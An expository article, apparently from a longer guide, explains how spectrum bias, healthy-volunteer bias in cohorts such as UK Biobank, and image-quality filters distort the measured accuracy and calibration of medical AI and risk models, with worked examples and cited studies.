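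The AUC also depends on who is included, because it averages the model's ranking performance over all pairs of one person with the disease and one without. If scores in each of the four groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, these rates imply an AUC of 0.998 for severe cases against volunteers, but only 0.83 for mild cases against look-alike conditions.

| | Curated dataset | Clinic |
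|---|---|---|
| Severe cases among the sick | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Look-alike conditions among the rest | None | 2 in 3 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 76% |
| Specificity | 98% | 86% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A developer who corrected only for prevalence would greatly overestimate the positive predictive value. If 5% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the dataset's sensitivity and specificity imply a value of 71%, whereas the clinic's own rates give 22%. Most of the gap comes from the comparison group. Replacing only the dataset's sensitivity with the clinic's lowers the 71% to 67%, while replacing only the specificity lowers it to 26%. In this example, leaving out patients with cysts and inflamed organs distorts the predictive value more than leaving out early tumours, the omission that developers who worry about spectrum tend to think of.

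### Why curated cohorts attract clear-cut patients

Case-control studies recruit people with and without a disease separately, after their diagnosis is settled, whereas doctors in a clinic see people whose diagnosis is not yet known. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that participants' disease status in these studies is often more clear-cut than it would be in practice. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". It applies the same criticism to AI, because a case-control test forces a choice between two distinct categories, whereas real patients may have look-alike conditions or several illnesses at once.

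Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. The women there are either definitely pregnant or accompanying friends and relatives who very probably aren't. Hardly anyone is in the first days of pregnancy, when the test is most likely to fail and roughly when a woman would want to use it. *Tips for learners of evidence-based medicine* points out that doctors don't need a test when a disease is obvious or very unlikely. It mentions a study of heart failure in which clinicians were already confident about most of the patients.

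Datasets used to test software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays can be unrepresentative of both the sick and the healthy. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, warn that vendors' datasets may contain more disease that is obvious on an X-ray than a screening programme would see. People with HIV and older adults can have atypical signs, which affects sensitivity. Children often have subtler signs than the lung cavities common in adults, and the World Health Organization recommends the software only for people aged 15 and over. Among people without active tuberculosis, old tuberculosis scars or chronic lung disease can raise the software's score and cause false alarms. A test set of clear cavities and clean lungs would leave out most of these people. The review gives reasons to expect inflated results but does not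 pool the studies to measure by how much.

### Comparing study designs

The most direct way to measure spectrum bias is to run one model on both kinds of patients, as researchers have done with dementia classifiers. Most of the older evidence instead comes from comparing published studies of the same test that recruited patients differently.

These comparisons use the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number:

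DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a DOR of 4 × 4 = 16, and a useless test has a DOR of 1. The relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR) is the DOR in studies with a given design feature divided by the DOR in studies of the same test without it. An RDOR above 1 means that studies with the feature report higher accuracy. In the example above, the model has a DOR of about 600 in the curated dataset and 19 in the clinic, so the RDOR is about 31.

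A 1999 analysis of 184 studies, cited in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, found that case-control designs raised the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) about threefold. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) checked this in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, using 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses not used in the 1999 analysis. These studies covered physical examinations, laboratory tests and imaging. Crowley, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) examined machine learning studies in *Empirical assessment of bias in machine learning diagnostic test accuracy studies*, using 281 tables of results from 114 publications.

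Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the last column of the table shows the apparent sensitivity and specificity of a test whose true values are both 80%, assuming the design feature inflates both equally.

| Design feature | Analysis | RDOR (95% interval) | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people and a separate control group | 1999 analysis | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 87% (85% to 89%) |
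| Severe cases and healthy controls | Rutjes and colleagues | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 90% (76% to 96%) |
| Other case-control designs | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4) | 81% (72% to 88%) |
| Patients not consecutive | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 83% (80% to 85%) |
| Case-control design, machine learning | Crowley and colleagues | 1.27 (0.97 to 1.66) | 82% (80% to 84%) |
| Design not reported, machine learning | Crowley and colleagues | 2.11 (1.43 to 3.1) | 85% (83% to 88%) |

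The RDOR of 4.9 stands out in the table, but it is one of the least informative numbers there. It rests on five studies in two meta-analyses. The design was associated with severe overestimation in the meta-analysis of a laboratory test for infection with gram-negative bacteria, and with a much smaller effect in the one on a short questionnaire about alcohol dependence. The interval runs from a 40% reduction in the DOR to a 37-fold increase, a range that includes no effect and even the RDOR of 31 from the invented example. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to quote as the size of spectrum bias, but an interval that includes 1 does not show that the bias is absent. The arithmetic of mixing easy and hard patients is a better reason to expect the bias than this estimate is.

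The RDOR of 1.1 for other case-control designs suggests that the problem is choosing extreme patients, and that collecting the two groups separately does little harm by itself. This would fit the Swedish mammography study, in which the cancers and the healthy women came from the same screening programme. But the interval extends to 3.4, so it is also compatible with the threefold effect from 1999. The 1999 interval is narrower partly because that analysis assumed a design feature had the same effect on every test. Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary between tests, which widened their intervals even though they had more than twice as many results.

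For machine learning, the interval of 0.97 to 1.66 is narrow enough to make a threefold average effect unlikely. It may not cover the most worrying kind of case-control study, since an average over all such designs can hide a few extreme ones. Studies that did not report their design had a larger RDOR, and they made up 28% of the total. If many of them were case-control studies, the estimate of 1.27 may well be too low. They may also have had other flaws in their methods. Crowley and colleagues found that 44% of studies validated their models internally without appropriate safeguards, which can raise apparent accuracy regardless of which patients are included.

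All these figures compare different studies, so differences that seem to come from a design feature may be due to something else about the teams that used it. Only one of the 487 studies that Rutjes and colleagues examined had every design feature they looked for. Poor reporting adds to the uncertainty, because many of the studies left out basic facts about how they chose patients.

Pooling studies does not remove the problem. In *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy studies*, Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues (2012) classified 95 meta-analyses covering 976 studies. Meta-analyses that mixed study designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy as those restricted to clinically relevant series of patients (odds ratio 3.07, interval 1.16 to 8.11). This ratio describes how often meta-analyses reported good accuracy, so it is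 not comparable with the RDORs in the table.

### Accuracy across ordinary clinics

Disease spectrum also varies between clinics, even without a case-control design. A 2023 analysis of 6,909 accuracy studies, which excluded case-control studies, found that accuracy changed with prevalence. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter (interval 1.37 to 1.58), and the odds of correctly clearing someone without the disease were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity where disease is rarest would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity where it is most common.

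Prevalence is probably a marker for spectrum, since randomly adding more people with the disease would change neither sensitivity nor specificity. Clinics with more disease tend to see more advanced disease, and their patients without it often have a similar condition, which makes them harder to rule out. The loss of specificity outweighs the gain in sensitivity. Multiplying the odds ratios for sensitivity (1.47) and specificity (0.47) gives 0.69, so the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is about 30% lower in the high-prevalence studies.

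*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison. It re-analysed 156 studies of 13 tests, separating patients who had come to a doctor for the first time from those already referred to a specialist. None of the tests showed the textbook pattern of lower sensitivity and higher specificity in unreferred patients. Seven showed the reverse, two had higher sensitivity and specificity in unreferred patients, and four had lower values of both.

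| Test | Sensitivity, unreferred minus referred | Specificity, unreferred minus referred |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for influenza A | +21 points | −1 point |
| Short memory test for dementia | +10 points | −7 points |
| Stool test for bowel disease, lower cut-off | −7 points | −19 points |
| Ultrasound for sinusitis | −22 points | −7 points |

Some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance. A few tests had only three studies in one of the settings. For the seven signs and symptoms, the intervals for the two settings overlapped except for loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19. The largest drop in specificity among these signs also differs between the abstract and the text, at 12 points in one and 31 in the other. Still, if referral had a large effect in the same direction on every test, at least one of the 13 should have shown it.

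The two analyses can be reconciled. Vijfschagt and colleagues note that most studies in the earlier analyses took place in hospitals, so those analyses mainly compared groups of referred patients with each other. Referral also does not always raise prevalence. Influenza and streptococcal throat infections were more common among unreferred patients, because family doctors treat nearly all cases of both.

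### Why the direction varies

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain part of the variation with a simulation. Everyone has a true value of some trait, such as fasting blood glucose, and anyone at or above 7.0 has the disease. The test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the line. If the population's values shift downwards, disease becomes rarer and the remaining sick people are mostly just over the line, so sensitivity falls. Most healthy people are now well below the line, so specificity rises.

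The simulated test is more accurate if the population forms two separate clusters, one healthy and one clearly sick, with few people in between. When 20% of people have the disease, the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in a population that forms a single group, but 98% and 99% in the clustered one. Recruiting patients from a hospital and controls from the community can produce such clusters.

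The paper illustrates this with an imaginary family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Another tested a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with a cold have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's, a difference that could decide whether a patient gets antibiotics.

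Referral can shift sensitivity and specificity even if it doesn't depend on severity. In a hypothetical population, 60 of 100 people with a disease have a shadow on an X-ray, as do 180 of 900 people without it. As a test for the disease, the shadow has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. A doctor refers everyone with a shadow and half of those without one. The specialist sees 80 people with the disease, of whom 60 have a shadow, and 540 without it, of whom 360 have none. Sensitivity is now 75% and specificity 67%. The DOR is 6 both before and after referral, so comparing DORs would miss the change. Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of their measure. The sensitivity and specificity of a model that reads the same X-ray the doctor used for the referral would shift in a similar way.

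In other cases, referral removes the patients who are easy to diagnose. Rutjes and colleagues found lower accuracy in studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than for their symptoms (RDOR 0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9). They speculate that doctors send patients they strongly suspect straight to treatment or a definitive test and never test those they think are well, which leaves the doubtful cases. Among machine-learning studies, however, recruiting participants for the test was associated with higher accuracy (RDOR 1.67, interval 1.08 to 2.59). The two categories may not be equivalent, since inviting people to try a new algorithm is different from referring a patient for a scan.

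Excluding patients can also make a test look better or worse than it is. Teams evaluating a new test may leave out complicated cases, which makes it look better. But if the procedure that confirms the diagnosis is expensive or invasive, they may leave out clear-cut cases because confirming them seems unnecessary, which makes the test look worse.

Human judgement also affects test accuracy, in ways that may not carry over to AI. A missed melanoma can be fatal, and Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest that family doctors therefore call a suspicious mole positive more readily than specialists do. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A model with a fixed threshold does not make this adjustment, although the doctor who decides how to act on its score still does. Milder disease and less experienced examiners may both have lowered the sensitivity of the ultrasound test for sinusitis among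 unreferred patients.

### A model meant only for a specialist clinic

A wider disease spectrum is not better in itself, and Ransohoff and Feinstein asked for an "appropriately broad" one. If a hospital wants a model only for its pancreatic surgery clinic, where four in five cancers are severe, the 92% sensitivity from the earlier example is the right figure, and the 76% from a test on unreferred patients would be biased. Similarly, Usher-Smith and colleagues say that a sample of people with symptoms or risk factors is appropriate for evaluating a diabetes test if doctors will use the test on such people, but misleading if they will use it to screen everyone.

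This justifies including patients with severe tumours in a curated cohort, but not healthy volunteers. People without cancer are referred to the surgery clinic because another doctor suspected it, so nearly all of them will have a cyst, an inflamed pancreas or something else that looks suspicious. No clinic sees only patients with severe tumours and healthy volunteers, and the model's specificity in the surgery clinic would be close to 80%, not 98%.

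Some severe tumours may not belong in the dataset either, if surgeons don't need the model for them. Suppose three in four severe cases are so obvious that they go straight to surgery without anyone running the model. Of every 100 patients with cancer, 20 severe and 20 mild cases remain, and the model's sensitivity among them is 84%. The model's target population can therefore be narrower than the patients who attend the clinic.

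The model's use can also widen later. If the hospital offers the model to family doctors, it will need to know how well the model finds mild disease, and a cohort built for the surgery clinic is poorly suited to measuring that. With 200 cancers in the test set, only 40 would be mild, so the 70% sensitivity for mild cases would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

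## Population: volunteers, hospital patients and everyone else

Two people with the same disease at the same stage can have very different chances of entering a dataset. Age, income, education, ethnicity and general health all affect who answers an invitation to join a study and who attends a hospital that collects data for research. Cohorts that recruit by invitation tend to attract people healthier than the general population (healthy-volunteer bias), while hospital datasets tend to contain sicker people.

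### UK Biobank's volunteers

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres. About 503,000 of them (5.5%) took part. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) compared the participants with non-participants and with national surveys. The participation rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. It was 9% among people aged 60 or over and 3% among those aged 40 to 44.

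The table compares participants aged 45 to 54 with people of the same age in the Health Survey for England, which samples households at random.

| | Men, UK Biobank | Men, survey | Women, UK Biobank | Women, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current smokers | 15% | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| Obese | 25.6% | 31.5% | 23.0% | 32.2% |
| Diabetes | 4.5% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Past heart attack | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
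| Abnormal heart rhythm | 1.5% | 5.7% | 1.4% | 5.7% |

Some gaps in the table may not be due to volunteering. An irregular heartbeat seems unlikely to keep people away so much more than a heart attack, so participants in the two studies may have been asked about it differently. The survey's diabetes figures also come from fewer than 400 people in each group.

Death records are more reliable. At ages 70 to 74, they show mortality 46% lower among male participants than among men in the population, and 56% lower among women. Participants who reached that age during the study had been well enough to visit an assessment centre only a few years earlier, when they joined in their sixties, so the gap may shrink with time. *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, a 2025 study, cites three American cohorts in which participants had lower mortality than non-participants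 for the first ten years, but not after more than 30 years.

The same study, *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, followed 466,163 participants for a median of 12 years. At national rates, 52,840 of them would have developed cancer, but only 47,535 did, 10% fewer. Cancers of the cervix, lung, oesophagus, and head and neck were more than 30% rarer than expected, but prostate cancer and melanoma were about 20% more common. The researchers suggest that health-conscious men more often ask for a blood test that detects prostate cancer, and that better-off participants may get more sun and have their moles checked more often. Volunteers can therefore be healthier than the population and still have more diagnoses of some diseases.

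The participants who later came for a scan were healthier still. *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* (Lyall, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) compared 47,920 people scanned by January 2021 with about 450,000 who had not been scanned. Some participants could not have an MRI scan because they had a pacemaker or a stent, and others had died before scanning began. The paper describes the differences as small to moderate by standardised effect size, but its figures imply that people without a scan had about twice the odds of diabetes and of coronary heart disease when they joined. The standardised effect sizes for these conditions are small because both are uncommon in the cohort.

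AI developers use brain scans from UK Biobank to define what is normal. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) presents a model that learns the usual range of brain measurements from this cohort, and acknowledges that the model has the cohort's bias towards healthy and well-off people. A patient's brain could look abnormal compared with the cohort but be typical for the patient's age in the wider population.

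### Hospital biobanks

People usually enter a hospital's records because they are ill or injured. In *To weight or not to weight?*, Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues (2024) compared UK Biobank with two American biobanks. The Michigan Genomics Initiative recruited mainly adults scheduled for procedures under anaesthesia, and 49% of its participants had a cancer diagnosis on record. The share was 27% in All of Us, a national programme that recruits through open invitations as well as clinics, and 26% in UK Biobank.

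The team then weighted each collection to resemble its target population, which was American adults for the Michigan data and All of Us, and everyone eligible to join for UK Biobank. The median diagnosis became 39% rarer in the Michigan data and 18% rarer in All of Us, but 6% more common in UK Biobank. Even after weighting, the median diagnosis was more than three times as common in the Michigan data as in UK Biobank. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in how illness is recorded in the United States and Britain.

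A hospital's research participants can also differ from its other patients. Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, studied a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which had enrolled 104,516 of about 1.57 million eligible patients. Of those enrolled, 70% received their primary care at UCLA, compared with 22% of the rest. A model using only health records could distinguish participants from other patients with an AUC of 0.85. Refusals were probably not the main reason for these differences, because 64% of the patients invited to enrol accepted, which implies that only about one in ten eligible patients was invited.

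### What selection does to a risk model

Many models of future disease have two parts, a baseline risk and a relative hazard that depends on the person's characteristics:

risk over ten years = 1 − (baseline survival)^(relative hazard)

Baseline survival is the share of people with reference characteristics who stay free of the disease for ten years. The relative hazard is a person's rate of disease divided by the rate in that reference group.

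Suppose volunteers develop a disease at a 30% lower rate than other people with the same characteristics. A model trained on them could estimate every relative hazard correctly and still overestimate baseline survival for everyone else. For a person whose true risk is 10%, it would predict a risk of 1 − 0.9^0.7, or 7.1%. If doctors offered treatment at a predicted risk of 10%, people whose true risk was between 10% and 14% would not be offered it.

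The gap in UK Biobank varies between groups. Cancer was 5% rarer than expected in men and 15% rarer in women, and melanoma was more common than expected except among the most deprived quarter of participants. A developer could correct a uniform gap by changing the baseline, much as the prevalence correction shifts every logit by a constant, but a single correction here would leave errors in each of these groups.

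Selection also changes the AUC, even if the model's risks are all correct. Suppose the disease is rare and the log-odds of the predicted risks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In a well-calibrated model, people who develop the disease then have log-odds that are higher by σ² on average, with the same spread. The difference between a random person who develops the disease and a random person who doesn't has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

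AUC = Φ(σ² / σ√2) = Φ(σ / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The AUC is 0.86 when σ = 1.5 and 0.70 in a cohort with half that spread. The model is equally accurate about each person's risk in both cohorts, but the narrower one has fewer easy pairs, such as an 80-year-old smoker and a 30-year-old non-smoker. An AUC measured on adults of all ages can therefore overstate how well a model will rank patients by risk if doctors use it only on people in their sixties.

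Finally, a model learns little about groups with few members in the dataset. UK Biobank has 236 participants who describe themselves as Bangladeshi, but would have about 1,600 if it matched the 2011 census. If a disease affects 5% of people, about 12 of the 236 would have it, and a developer who set aside a fifth of the data for testing would have two or three cases to measure the model's sensitivity. This shortfall is hard to see from the cohort's overall ethnic makeup, since 94.6% of participants are white, compared with 94.5% of people of the same age in the 2001 census and 91.3% in 2011.

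### Primary-care models tested on volunteers

QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British doctors use it to decide whom to treat. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built it from the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 at English general practices (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). These records are much closer to routine data than those of a volunteer cohort.

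Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested QRISK3 and two other models on 302,670 UK Biobank participants. QRISK3 had an AUC of 0.72 in women and 0.69 in men, compared with 0.86 in men in its original validation on general-practice patients. An earlier test in UK Biobank found almost the same values, and an AUC below 0.62 among participants aged 65 or older. Much of the drop from the original validation is to be expected, because age is the strongest predictor of cardiovascular disease and UK Biobank has a narrower age range, with nobody recruited in their twenties or eighties.

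QRISK3 also predicted more disease than occurred, especially in older participants. The obvious explanation is that the volunteers were healthy, but some of the excess may come from how the team counted events. The team relied on hospital records, death registers and participants' own reports, so it may have missed milder illness that only a family doctor had recorded. The paper's calibration slopes are hard to use as a measure of the error. The fitted line for women implies an observed risk of 7% at a predicted risk of zero, although only 4.2% of all the women had an event.

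Kastrati and colleagues conclude that the models overestimate risk in the general population and that treatment thresholds may need revision. For QRISK3 this does not follow, because UK Biobank participants do not represent the general population. Their own summary of the original validation shows that QRISK3 underestimated risk among general-practice patients, predicting 4.7% for women and 6.4% for men when the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%. Lowering its predictions to fit UK Biobank would make them less accurate for the patients it is meant for.

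A machine-learning model from Denmark had similar trouble. In *Development and validation of a model for stratifying haematological malignancy risk*, Christensen, Sachs and colleagues (2026) trained it to predict blood cancers from blood counts that family doctors had ordered in the east of the country, then tested it on patients in the west and on UK Biobank participants. The table gives the AUC for predicting a diagnosis within six months.

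| Disease | Eastern Denmark | Western Denmark | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Myelodysplastic neoplasms | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Myeloproliferative neoplasms | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Doctors had a reason to order the Danish patients' blood tests, whereas UK Biobank took blood from everyone who attended. People about to be diagnosed with acute leukaemia may also have felt too unwell to volunteer. But selection may not explain the whole drop. UK Biobank has no counts of blasts, the immature blood cells whose presence helped the model predict acute myeloid leukaemia. It also had so few diagnoses within six months (fewer than about 210 across all blood cancers) that the AUCs for individual cancers are imprecise.

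Moving a model from community cohorts to hospital patients can make its predictions too low. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* (2026) reports a model that identifies chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women. It performed acceptably in community cohorts from the United States and Britain but failed in a Chinese hospital cohort, where it underestimated risk. Both the country and the type of patient changed, so the test can't show which mattered more.

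### Do associations in volunteers hold for everyone?

Fry and colleagues defend UK Biobank despite the bias they measured. They accept that it cannot show how common a disease is, but maintain that associations between exposures and diseases "may be widely generalizable". For smoking and heart disease, the argument needs four premises:

- The aim is to compare smokers with non-smokers inside the cohort, and not to measure how common smoking or heart disease is in the country.
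- The cohort includes enough people of both kinds. UK Biobank has a low share of smokers, but that still means tens of thousands of people.
- Smoking multiplies the risk of heart disease by the same amount in volunteers as in everyone else.
- Volunteering does not distort the comparison, as it would if smokers joined only when they were unusually fit.

Few people dispute the aim or the numbers. The disagreement is about whether effects are the same in volunteers and whether volunteering distorts comparisons.

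Supporters of the argument can point to experiments. *Is representativeness the right question?* (Schooling and Jones, 2014) notes that animal studies and randomised trials test causal theories without representative samples. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (2025) describes a stronger argument by Rothman and colleagues, that researchers should avoid representative samples because separate studies of different age groups, for example, can reveal an effect that a pooled sample would hide.

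Keyes and Westreich (2019), in *UK Biobank, big data, and the consequences of non-representativeness*, challenged UK Biobank's claim. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* also points out a central problem: the size of an association can depend on how common effect modifiers are. These are characteristics that change how strongly an exposure acts. Suppose a pollutant raises the risk of a disease from 2% to 3% in non-smokers and from 4% to 12% in smokers. If 20% of people smoke, as among women aged 45 to 54 in the national survey, exposure doubles the average risk, from 2.4% to 4.8%. If 11% smoke, as among the women in UK Biobank, exposure multiplies the average risk by 1.8. Both figures are correct for their own group. A model that includes smoking and its interaction with the pollutant could give the right risks in both groups, but only if the developers had measured smoking.

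The best evidence for UK Biobank comes from *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* (Batty, Gale and colleagues, 2020), which compared it with 18 representative surveys from England and Scotland. The surveys covered 89,895 people of the same ages and had an average response rate of 68%. People who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who had never smoked in UK Biobank, and at 1.99 times the rate in the surveys. Every risk factor examined was associated with cardiovascular death in the same direction in both.

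Smoking had a weaker association with lung cancer in UK Biobank than in the surveys, and high blood pressure had a weaker association with cardiovascular death. An earlier version of the analysis put the hazard ratio for high blood pressure at 1.89 in UK Biobank and 2.56 in the surveys. Batty and colleagues chose risk factors that were already well established, so their result provides little evidence about weaker associations. Within UK Biobank, Lyall and colleagues found that coronary heart disease had a weaker association with slow reactions among people who later had a scan than among those who did not.

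The genetic evidence is less favourable. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, weighted participants to match the Health Survey for England on 14 characteristics, then repeated genetic analyses of 19 traits. Among 1,690 genetic variants with a significant association, weighting reduced the effect by at least a fifth for 25% and increased it by at least a fifth for 17%. It also raised the genetic correlation between insomnia and risk-taking from 0.02 to 0.31.

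Some of these changes are probably noise. Weighting cut the effective sample from about 270,000 people to about 100,000, which made standard errors about 1.7 times as large. For a variant that barely reached significance, the standard error after weighting would be about 30% of the effect, so the estimate could easily change by a fifth by chance. Schoeler and colleagues found no evidence that any variant's effect had changed direction, and only 5 of 153 genetic correlations differed significantly.

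Their comparison of ordinary characteristics avoids this problem because it needs no weights. Age and overall health had a correlation of −0.13 in the national survey but only −0.01 in UK Biobank, presumably because older people tend to volunteer only if they are well. In another study, *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, census-based weights changed nearly all the associations examined and reversed a few (cited in Chiolero, 2026, *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*).

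These findings are compatible because Batty and colleagues tested strong, mostly physical causes of death, whereas the largest distortions in the genetic study involved education, lifestyle and behaviour, which also influence who volunteers. UK Biobank is therefore reasonable for studying the causes of heart disease, but its associations between social circumstances and health need more caution.

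### Why a prediction model needs more than an association

Hazard ratios of 1.89 and 2.56 would give a researcher the same answer about whether high blood pressure causes cardiovascular death, but they could give a doctor different estimates of whether a patient's risk is high enough to treat. If the patient's risk without high blood pressure were 5%, the ratios would give risks of 9.2% and 12.3%, which are on opposite sides of a 10% treatment threshold.

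The doctor also needs the correct baseline risk, which a volunteer cohort cannot supply. Schooling and Jones see no need for representative samples in experiments but consider them immensely valuable for building risk models, which they say need regular updates because disease rates change. Developers can combine cohort data with representative data. *Prediction of incident heart failure in individuals without prior cardiovascular disease* took the relative risks for its model from UK Biobank and 24 other cohorts, then recalibrated the model to disease rates from population-representative sources in each European region. This corrects the baseline but still relies on the relative risks being right.

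Relative risks are also harder to trust when a model uses many predictors that are not causes. For example, QRISK3 includes a deprivation score, which stands in for diet, work, housing and much else. Such a predictor is useful only if it correlates with the same things in the target population as in the training data. A flexible AI model can use hundreds of such relationships, and nobody has checked most of them against a representative survey.

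In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its predicted rates closely matched the observed ones in participants held back from training, but those people were volunteers too. The team also tested the model on 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters, which is a much stronger test of generalisability, and reports that the model had learnt biases from its training data. UK Biobank recruited only people who had survived to about 40, so its data include no deaths in childhood or early adulthood, even though Delphi-2M can simulate a life from birth.

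### Ethnicity, geography and skin tone

In the UCLA biobank, 57% of participants were white, compared with 43% of patients who had not enrolled. The odds of enrolment were 0.60 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 0.76 times as high for Hispanic patients. Participation also varies by region within a country. In UK Biobank, it was 9.6% in South West England and 4.3% in the west of Scotland. UK Biobank did not invite people who lived far from an assessment centre.

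Skin tone raises a separate problem for models that analyse photographs, because it changes the image itself. The same rash can look different on dark and light skin, so a training set made up mostly of images of light skin may include few examples of how the disease looks in other patients. People in one ethnic category can have very different skin tones, so a developer who wants to report accuracy by skin tone has to record it directly rather than infer it from ethnicity.

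Even a representative sample would include few people from small groups. If UK Biobank had matched the census exactly, only about 1,600 of its half a million participants would have been Bangladeshi. All of Us deliberately recruits more people from groups that medical research has neglected. In the sample that Salvatore and colleagues studied, 55% of participants were non-Hispanic white, compared with 63% of American adults. As with enrichment for a rare disease, this recruitment makes the raw dataset less like the population but gives developers more cases for training models and measuring their accuracy in each of these groups.

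## Quality filters: removing poor images and incomplete records

A quality filter is a rule that removes poor images or incomplete records before training or testing. It can exclude study participants, even those with the disease being studied, because a photograph is blurred or a record has gaps. Image filters often remove people in poor health, who are harder to photograph or scan. Filters that require complete health records tend to remove healthy people, because doctors run fewer tests on them.

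### Grading a photograph of the retina

Most of the evidence on image-quality filters comes from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Clinics use these photographs to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The camera photographs the retina through the eye's pupil and lens, so a small pupil, a cloudy lens, a blink or a badly aimed camera can spoil the image.

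Graders usually sort the photographs into two or three classes. For the public collection EyeQ, two experts labelled 28,792 photographs as good, usable or reject. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports 3,215 rejects among the 16,244 images in its test set, or 20%. In *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2020) wrote more explicit rules for wide-angle photographs. An image was poor if more than a third of the retina or more than half of the macula (the centre of the retina) was hidden, or if a grader could not make out the blood vessels in the macula or around the optic nerve. Three specialists graded 40,562 images, and a fourth settled the 679 on which they disagreed. They rated 19% as poor.

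The standard for an acceptable image depends on who sets it. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader judged 105 images ungradable, but two others both judged 30 of these gradable. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) counted an image as ungradable whenever its two graders disagreed. Automated filters require a numerical cut-off. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) describes a filter for UK Biobank's photographs with a cut-off of 0.5, which the paper calls arbitrary.

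### Whose images fail

*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that participants with an ungradable image of at least one eye were older, more deprived, and more likely to be male or from an ethnic minority than those whose images were all gradable. They also had higher rates of every medical condition the researchers considered. UK Biobank volunteers are already unusually healthy, so dropping these images makes the sample even healthier.

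Cataract, a clouding of the lens, is a common cause of ungradable eye photographs. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study of a hand-held camera, 69% of the ungradable images taken without dilating the pupil came from eyes with a cloudy lens (285 of 412). In *DeepFundus*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) checked 1,655 blurred photographs from a Chinese hospital against pictures of the front of the eye. They attributed 514 to clouding inside the eye and the other 1,141 to technical faults. Image quality also suffers when patients cannot keep still. *DeepQuality improves infant retinopathy screening* found quality defects in 58.3% of about two million photographs of infants' eyes. Tremor can blur an MRI scan and breathing can blur a CT scan. In brain scans, a model can even learn to use such blur as a shortcut for detecting dementia.

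A filter on retinal photographs thus selects against people with cataract. In some datasets but not others, it also selects against people with the disease a model is meant to detect. At two hospitals, Li and colleagues found that each of three kinds of retinal or optic nerve disease was more common in poor images wherever they checked for it. They suggest this is because people with retinal disease struggle to fix their gaze on the camera's target.

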